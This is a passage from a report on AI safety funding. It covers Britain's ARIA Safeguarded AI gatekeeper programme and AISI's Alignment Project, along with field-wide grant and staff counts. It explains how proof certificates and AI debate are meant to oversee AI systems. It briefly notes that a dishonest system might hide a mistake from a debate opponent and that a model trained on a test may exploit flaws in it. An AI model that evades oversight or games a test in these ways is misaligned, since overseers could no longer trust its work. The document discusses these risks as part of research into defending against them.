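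The two company programmes were too small for the field to depend on them. Together they announced about $20 million over several years, while Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 alone. The OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees could give enough to make the field dependent on them. Companies have less control over employees' gifts, since the money belongs to the donors, and Manifund's regrantors from AI companies have mostly backed outside groups. But the foundation's wealth and much of the employees' wealth depend on the value of a few AI companies, so both could shrink together, as technology and cryptocurrency fortunes did in 2022.

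## British public money for theoretical alignment: ARIA and the Alignment Project

In 2024 and 2025, two British state programmes began to pay for mathematical work on AI safety, when theorists could get little from private donors. Government research budgets are also not directly tied to the value of a few AI companies. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research across the sciences, runs Safeguarded AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, using its own money and contributions from companies, foundations and other governments.

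| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2024 | July 2025 |
| Money | £59 million, to the end of 2027 | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Awards | 22 theory teams, plus teams for software, social questions and applications | 60 projects |
| Calls open to theorists in autumn 2026 | None | None |

### Checking an AI's actions against a model

ARIA set out its plan in early 2024 under the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad. ARIA wanted to be able to put a number on the risk of using an AI system, as engineers do for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It would do this by building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what other AI systems propose to do. The method has four steps:

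1. People, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system will act on, such as a power grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write a safety specification, which states what must not happen and how likely it may be. It might cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.
3. The AI system proposes a way of acting, together with a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the proposal meets the specification in the model.
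4. A small program that people trust checks the certificate. If the check fails, a simpler backup controller takes over.

Suppose an AI system is draining a water tank during a storm. In the model, the level falls by 1 cm each minute with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 cm with probability 1/3, until the tank is empty. The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overflow. The system offers a certificate in the form of a risk score, (1/2)^d, where d is the distance in centimetres from the water to the brim. Each minute the score halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3, so on average it stays the same. Because the score equals 1 at an overflow and never rises on average, it is always at least as large as the chance of an overflow. With the water 10 cm below the brim, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024, and the gatekeeper accepts the plan. At 9 cm the certificate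 guarantees only that the chance is at most 1 in 512, so the backup controller shuts the inlet.

Such a certificate can be hard to find, but checking it takes a line of arithmetic. People can therefore let a powerful AI system search for certificates without trusting it. They still have to trust the model, because the proof doesn't cover a storm worse than the one they described. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, accepts that people will have to audit the specifications and assumptions especially carefully.

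### Who received ARIA's money

The original programme had three technical areas. One would build the mathematical languages and software, another would train AI systems to use them, and the last would apply the results to real problems.

Work on the languages and software had four parts. The theory teams were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for writing models, specifications and certificates. Others would build a store for models and proofs that many AI agents could use at once, and tools to help people write and check specifications. The fourth part dealt with social questions, such as who decides how much risk is acceptable.

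Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice about the theory call, lists up to £3.5 million for the first year and an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory teams. If the budget did not change, the teams received an average of about £160,000 each that year.

Universities, mostly in Britain, employ the leaders of 16 of the 22 teams. Many projects use category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine, or develop logics for programs that involve chance. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on certificates like the one in the tank example. Fernando Rosas at Sussex uses computational mechanics, the theory that Simplex applies to language models. ARIA also funded two people it lists as independent researchers, the philosopher David Corfield and the mathematician Matteo Capucci.

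Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest case of a recipient who needed the money, because by 2024 she could no longer count on LTFF and MIRI, which had agreed to pay her stipend. ARIA funds her learning-theoretic work through the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). Most of the other theory teams had probably never relied on alignment donors, so ARIA did more to bring them into AI safety than to replace lost funding.

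ARIA's programme is built around proofs, but it also paid for some governance work. It chose six teams for the social questions, including one at the Institute for Law & AI that studies how to make AI systems obey the law. The institute used to be the Legal Priorities Project, an FTX Future Fund grantee, and it too had lost money after 2022. Most of the other five teams work on public deliberation, collective choice or the governance of AI developers.

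### How the programme changed

ARIA set aside £18 million for training AI systems to use the new tools. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals, then invited anyone to apply by 1 October 2025 for a single grant of the full amount.

ARIA never made the £18 million grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the grant was meant to achieve. When he told colleagues that they would probably not choose anyone, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

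ARIA next cancelled the larger awards it had planned for applications and moved that area towards cybersecurity. It had intended to fund early studies and then give much larger sums to two to four teams. It let the early studies finish, including one in which a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and modelled how the chains operate. ARIA had assumed that developers might keep the riskiest AI systems off the open market, which would have created demand for a safer way to release them, but by then it considered that assumption false.

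Ammann took over as director in 2026, and davidad became an adviser. She came from alignment theory, having founded Principles of Intelligence, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported under its earlier name, PIBBSS. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and an international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and control systems that come with proofs of correctness.

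ARIA left theorists' contracts unchanged and moved the £18 million into the area that includes theory, though most of it may pay for software. The link to alignment became weaker, however. A firewall with a proof is safer, but the proof doesn't show whether the AI system that wrote it has the goals its developers intended.

ARIA has already allocated all the money for tooling. In September 2026 it opened a call for teams working in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and it expects to fund only a few. A mathematician would need an engineering partner to have much chance of being funded.

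### What the Alignment Project asked for

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the project would offer grants, £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and a route for start-ups to raise venture capital. Most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million.

The Alignment Project's first partners included Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation (the main British research funder), and Canadian public bodies. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund joined later. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total reported in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

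In its call for proposals on LessWrong, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, and it ordered them roughly from most theoretical to most experimental. The areas included information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory, according to *AISI Alignment Project*, My Research Connect's listing for applicants. An early reader found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical" in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*.

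Much of the agenda concerned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges only the point on which they finally disagree. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, helped invent debate before he joined the institute.

Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, explains why this could succeed. Suppose one system states the sum of about a million numbers and another says it is wrong. The judge asks the first system for the sum of each half. If the total is wrong but the two sums add up to it, at least one of them must also be wrong, and the second system points to it. They split that half the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, because 2^20 is slightly over a million, and the judge looks it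 up. The judge has done 20 additions instead of a million. Theorists want to know which real questions people can divide like this, and whether a dishonest system could hide a mistake so well that its opponent couldn't find it.

Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University and one of UK AISI's advisers, argued on the institute's website that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training a model to pass a test may teach it to exploit flaws in the test, but a correct proof has no flaws to exploit unless one of its assumptions is false.

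Open Philanthropy's open call earlier in 2025 had leaned towards experiments on language models. Much of the difference between the two funders' priorities probably comes from their staff. AISI's agenda was most detailed in the areas where its own researchers had worked, and Open Philanthropy's list had a similar bias towards its staff's areas.

### The first awards

AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (about 7.5%). Its researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a separate panel judged the proposals.

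The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* gave staff about a week to sort the first-stage applications. Even if the sorting took longer, few private funders could have attempted it. Ajeya Cotra had too few staff to run an open call in 2023, whereas AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

AISI described three of the awards:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow. Bengio is also one of the project's advisers, although AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account.
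- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and information could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Part of their work concerns memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget, which an employer can't do to a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method, borrowed from physics, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works, developers could predict better what kind of model their training will produce.

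Canada's share of the awards came through the research organisation CIFAR. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported one-year awards of $165,000 each to four projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Amii (2026), an Alberta AI institute, named two of the recipients, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who already held publicly funded research chairs.

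None of these recipients is known to have been short of money after 2022. AISI was trying to bring in people from other fields, and established professors were well placed to write a good proposal in six weeks. Some of the other awards may have gone to former grantees of LTFF or the FTX Future Fund.

### Whether governance brought money to theory

Britain set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of its summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. The institute hired alignment researchers to advise the government, and within two years they were running a fund and using it to seek help from complexity theorists. Without the rise of AI policy, the government would not have had the institute, and probably not the fund. This is the strongest evidence that the turn to governance also brought theory new money, even though the two competed for funding.

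ARIA is weaker evidence because Parliament passed the law that created it in February 2022, before most politicians took an interest in AI risk, and because it funds many subjects unrelated to AI. However, the case for Safeguarded AI depended partly on governance, since davidad hoped that working examples would persuade governments to require gatekeepers.

British public funding was large by the standards of theoretical alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million and valued ARIA's £59 million at $79 million. ARIA's money covers about three and a half years, or about $23 million a year, and much of it is for software and applications. ARIA's theory call alone was worth about $4.7 million in its first year at the same exchange rate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended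 only about $0.7 million for theory in its main round of 2024. If a tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million went to theory, that would be about $3.6 million, close to the fund's $4.0 million in 2025.

Most of this money was for a kind of theory that few alignment donors had ever funded, so the combined total overstates how much agent foundations researchers gained. Private funders also continued to fund theory. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 in January 2025 for Timaeus, which uses Watanabe's mathematics to study learning.

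Some of the Alignment Project's money may not have increased total funding for safety research, because Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund were already paying for such research and could have spent the same amounts through their own programmes. AISI also recruited researchers from the field it was funding, including David Krueger, and its American counterpart hired Paul Christiano from the Alignment Research Center. For a small theory group, losing its founder could matter more than winning a grant, and few of the people who left theory for government were replaced by someone with the same ideas.

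### Eligibility and independent researchers

Independent researchers could apply to the Alignment Project, but the rules suited universities. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, which ruled out most doctoral students. AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. Career changers without a research record had little chance of funding.

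The smallest grant was £50,000 (about $67,000), while LTFF's average grant had been just under $40,000. Someone who needed only six months' salary would have had to propose a bigger project.

AISI normally paid a month in arrears, after the recipient had reported on progress, though it could make one early payment in exceptional cases. A small charity hosting two theorists on a one-year grant of £240,000 would have to find £20,000 for the first month's costs before receiving any money, and more if a payment was late. A university could easily cover this, but a charity with no reserves might have to turn the grant down.

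Grants were also short. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for the projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months across the programme. It would fund a doctoral student only for the part of the degree that fell within the project. Theoretical work can take much longer, as MIRI spent about ten years on agent foundations before its leaders lost hope. A theorist on one of these grants would therefore have to keep seeking renewals, much like someone funded by LTFF.

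ARIA seems to have been more flexible, since it funded Corfield and Capucci outside a university. But ARIA chose the problem, so a theorist whose ideas did not help build its modelling language had no reason to apply.

### Dependence on government priorities

When the Alignment Project opened, the UK government said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. Those aims favour research that makes AI systems trustworthy soon. Ministers with the same aims could as easily spend the money on testing current models or on security.

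City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that the fund's reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence. AISI tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which support the fund. Even if AISI ran the selection fairly, it could find it awkward to depend on companies whose models it tests.

On 20 February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said instead that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. It put the first round's awards at more than £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each, so the money announced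 in February may already have been spent.

Theorists who missed the September 2025 deadline had therefore waited a year without a new round opening. Those with ARIA contracts have until the end of 2027, when Safeguarded AI is due to finish. Ammann is still considering another call for applications in 2027, but has announced no further call for theory.

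## Did governance take the money and the people? Counts across the whole field

If governance work displaced technical research across the field, technical grants should have fallen as governance grants rose, and technical researchers should have moved into policy jobs. Field-wide counts provide only a rough test of both predictions.

### Grants by year

No single source covers every year from 2020 to 2026, so the table joins several.

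| Year | AI safety grants | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10–50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of all spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2021 | At least $101 million | Open Philanthropy ($81.7 million) and two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI ($19.6 million) |
| 2022 | About $113 million | Open Philanthropy ($69 million), FTX Future Fund ($32 million), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($7 million), LTFF ($5 million) |
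| 2023 | About $90 million | Open Philanthropy ($46 million), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million), NSF ($10 million), LTFF ($4 million) |
| 2024 | $111 million | Eight named funders and $1 million for others |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Eight funders in a 2026 digest |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | The same digest's forecasts |

Most of the figures for 2022 to 2024 come from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The 2022 amounts for Open Philanthropy and LTFF are the number of grants multiplied by the average grant size, both from a LessWrong commenter's count. Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history of the field based on 323 dated events.

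Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and LTFF together gave about $81 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. Total funding across the field fell in 2023 because FTX's funding had ended, and recovered in 2024 mainly because of new programmes such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

The fivefold jump in 2025 is partly due to a change in what was counted. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $63.6 million for 2024, while the digest puts them at $400 million for 2025. The digest's figure may include some grants for other catastrophic risks, and its total includes large donors that McAleese left out. Funding did grow, but probably by less than fivefold.

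### Who was giving in 2025 and 2026

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
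| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | 1 |
| LTFF | $3 million | Closing | 1 |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | **$1.79 billion** | **109** |

Several of the forecasts are weak. The compiler reached Longview's $350 million by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round alone came to more than twice the fund's forecast. Some of the money also goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified that fund's 89 grantees from their websites and put AI's share at 86%.

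If the forecasts are right, each of the 109 staff will have to direct about $16 million in 2026. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a public database of projects seeking money and argues that AI safety has too few grantmakers to spend the coming billions well, especially on small projects. The database's founders planned to test it with $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each.

### How the totals mislead

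Records usually count a multi-year grant entirely in the year the donor made it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $1.5 million in governance grants in 2020 and $18.4 million in 2023, a twelvefold rise. But in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Spreading that grant evenly adds $11 million to each year from 2019 to 2023. Governance funding then rises from $12.5 million in 2020 to $29.4 million in 2023, a little more than double.

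Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. McAleese's 2024 total, for example, includes NSF's $10 million in full, although Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of that programme. If Open Philanthropy's share is also counted among its own grants, the total is up to $2.5 million too high. The digest's totals for 2025 and 2026 have the same flaw.

Funders also publish some grants late or never. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a count of grants by funders close to effective altruism, first concluded that their giving had fallen steadily since 2022. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared after the author added estimates for missing grants and several more funders.

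Grant totals leave out other kinds of money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million that investors put into safety start-ups, including interpretability companies such as Goodfire. *Announcing Trace* introduces a larger database that can divide grants by cause area. It had tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, more than twice the sum of the yearly totals above to 2025, so it must include much that they omit. Automated programs collect most of its data, so it can't fill gaps that funders leave in their own records.

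### Technical and governance money

Few records separate technical safety work from governance work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023, which would make governance 43% of the two together. But its dataset is incomplete. It includes only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, while Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023. It also classes large government programmes, including the British taskforce that became AISI, as "field-building". Counting them as governance or technical work would give a very different split.

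*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's AI grants into policy and non-policy, mostly by grant name. Excluding model evaluations, non-policy grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. The author projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022. But evaluations made up 68% of the $28 million in technical grants recorded so far in 2024. Including evaluations and assuming the same pace of grants, the 2024 total would be about $34 million, or about 45% less than in 2022.

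The next table adds the other main sources of funding for technical research. The first row uses the analysis just described. The FTX figure includes a few policy grants, and LTFF's 2024 figure includes some governance funding.

| Source of technical grants | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $62 million | $34 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $20 million | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $4 million |
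| LTFF | $4 million | $4 million |
| NSF, Superalignment Fast Grants and AI Safety Fund | None | $23 million |
| **Total** | **$93 million** | **$65 million** |

By this estimate, technical researchers lost about $28 million a year between 2022 and 2024, while governance funding grew. The FTX bankruptcy removed $20 million. Open Philanthropy's grants fell by another $28 million, but three new technical programmes offset most of that drop.

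Open Philanthropy's fall is the part that governance might explain, since its other AI grants probably grew. Subtracting $34 million from McAleese's figure for 2024 leaves about $30 million, which could be governance grants or technical grants that Open Philanthropy published later. But Open Philanthropy's 2022 total probably includes the $16.6 million round for professors. If those grants were for three years, spreading them over that period reduces the fall to about $12 million. By Ajeya Cotra's narrower count, technical grants did not fall between 2022 and 2023. A shortage of grantmakers could explain the remaining $12 million as easily as governance could.

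Governance money could also have come from outside AI safety. *Historical EA funding data* found that Open Philanthropy's AI grants had grown while its grants for other threats to humanity's future stayed about the same, and concluded that the extra AI money was either new or came from causes such as global health. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, forecast in 2023 that its money from Open Philanthropy would drop from $251 million that year to $71 million in 2025. That forecast drop of $180 million is larger than McAleese's total for all AI safety grants in 2024. One reader doubted that other catastrophic risks had kept their funding, because several well-known groups working on them had shrunk.

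In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend more through its technical open call alone than the $34 million estimated for all of 2024. The evidence for displacement is therefore strongest for 2023 and 2024, before the total began to grow quickly.

### Counting the people

McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety, with a range of 99 to 558, and about 100 on other AI safety work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimates to 600 for technical work and 500 for other work. These are full-time equivalents. The other work includes policy, advocacy and some forecasting, and is mostly governance in a broad sense.

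For the 2025 count, McAleese used an AI research tool and ordinary searches to find organisations. He then guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety, based on its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

His figures show how technical research can grow while its share falls:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 300 | 600 | 2 times |
| Non-technical staff | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
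| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 times |
| Technical share | 75% | 55% | |

On these figures, technical research gained people, but its share of the field fell. To keep a 75% share of 1,100 people, it would have needed 825, or 225 more than it had. Those 225 are the extra people it would have had if it had grown as fast as the whole field, not people who left technical work.

Even the drop in the technical share of staff, from 75% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, may be much smaller than it looks, because the two counts used different lists of organisations. The 2025 lists give founding dates, which allows a fairer comparison. Organisations on them that already existed in 2022 have 386 technical and 294 non-technical staff, a technical share of 57%. The full 2025 lists have 604 technical and 489 non-technical staff, a share of 55%. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from including more governance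 groups in the later count.

This second comparison is also flawed, because it assumes, as McAleese's 2025 model does, that each organisation has always been its current size. It therefore overstates the 2022 size of any group that has grown since. If governance groups grew faster than technical ones, their 2022 sizes are overstated more, and the technical share really fell by between 2 and 20 percentage points. Organisations founded after 2022 employ about 40% of the staff on each of the technical and governance lists.

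Three government bodies employ 85 of the 195 people listed at non-technical organisations founded after 2022: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at AISI and 10 at its American counterpart. Alignment donors don't pay these salaries, so cutting the jobs would not have freed any money for alignment researchers. AISI also has 50 people on the technical list, more than any other organisation.

### Who the staff counts miss

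Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to both undercounting and overcounting. One argued that it in effect counted staff at AI safety organisations, and so missed academics who study safety without using the label. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where McAleese had counted 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated some governance groups. Correcting any such overestimate would raise the technical share.

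The lists also omit almost all independent researchers. MIRI appears as a technical organisation with ten people that closed in 2024, and again as an advocacy organisation with five. Abram Demski dropped out of the technical count when he lost his job but was still doing theory in 2026, so the two entries give a false impression that half of the theorists became campaigners. If an independent researcher had left the field when their grant ran out in 2023, the total would not have changed.

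### Did technical researchers move to governance?

Nobody has published the share of technical researchers who moved into governance or the share who moved to companies. Surveys of training-programme alumni come closest, but they mention only a few people in policy jobs and give no figure for moves into governance.

If one in ten of the 300 technical researchers of 2022 had switched to governance, those 30 people would have filled between 8% and 15% of the new places in non-technical work, which grew by between 195 and 400 people, depending on which comparison is right. Most governance staff must have come from somewhere else, such as law, government or university courses. Some of them might have trained in technical research if policy had not attracted them first, and no count of people who switched would include them.

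Companies may have competed more strongly than governance organizations for technical people. McAleese counted 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in 2025, 15% of the total, though readers thought some of these numbers were too low. A theorist who joins one of those teams stays in the technical count, but one who moves to a team making models more capable drops out of it. One reader thought that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety staff. That estimate comes from a comment on a chart, so it is weak evidence. But companies hiring machine learning engineers draw from the same pool as alignment nonprofits, while think tanks hiring lawyers mostly do not.

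### Governance groups were short of money too

Many governance groups reported shortages, which would be surprising if donors had simply moved money from technical research to governance. After the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, Benjamin Todd wrote that governance groups outside the United States needed more donors, and he advised people to support those in their own countries. The fund had given $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to the center's political arm, and he thought both could use more.

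Good Ventures had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning policy groups, and Open Philanthropy's governance team was turning down projects for lack of time. These shortages are evidence against a simple transfer from technical research to governance, but they don't rule out a partial one. Demand for governance money may have grown faster than the supply, so both kinds of work could have been short even if governance had gained at technical research's expense.

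### What funders would otherwise have done

The totals can't show what donors would have funded if AI policy had never become popular. Donors might have given the same money to alignment research, saved it, or spent it on global health. Interest in governance also brought in funders, such as the British government, that might otherwise have given nothing.

McAleese's 2022 model, made before the boom, is a rough guide to how many technical staff there would have been without it. It predicted 484 by 2025, and his later count found 604, about a quarter more. Part of the difference comes from his later count including more organisations, which also raised his estimates for earlier years. Still, the comparison gives no sign that governance slowed technical hiring.

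One of Open Philanthropy's technical grantmakers later wrote that when it checked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding. If that is right, some of the money that went to governance could not have been spent quickly on technical projects. However, Open Philanthropy could only find projects that its staff and advisers recognised as excellent, and theorists had particular trouble convincing them.

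Field-wide counts are least useful for tracking theorists because there are so few of them. The 2025 list has 604 technical staff, of whom eight are at active organisations in agent foundations. If all eight had lost their jobs, the total would have fallen by just over 1%, far less than the margin of error.
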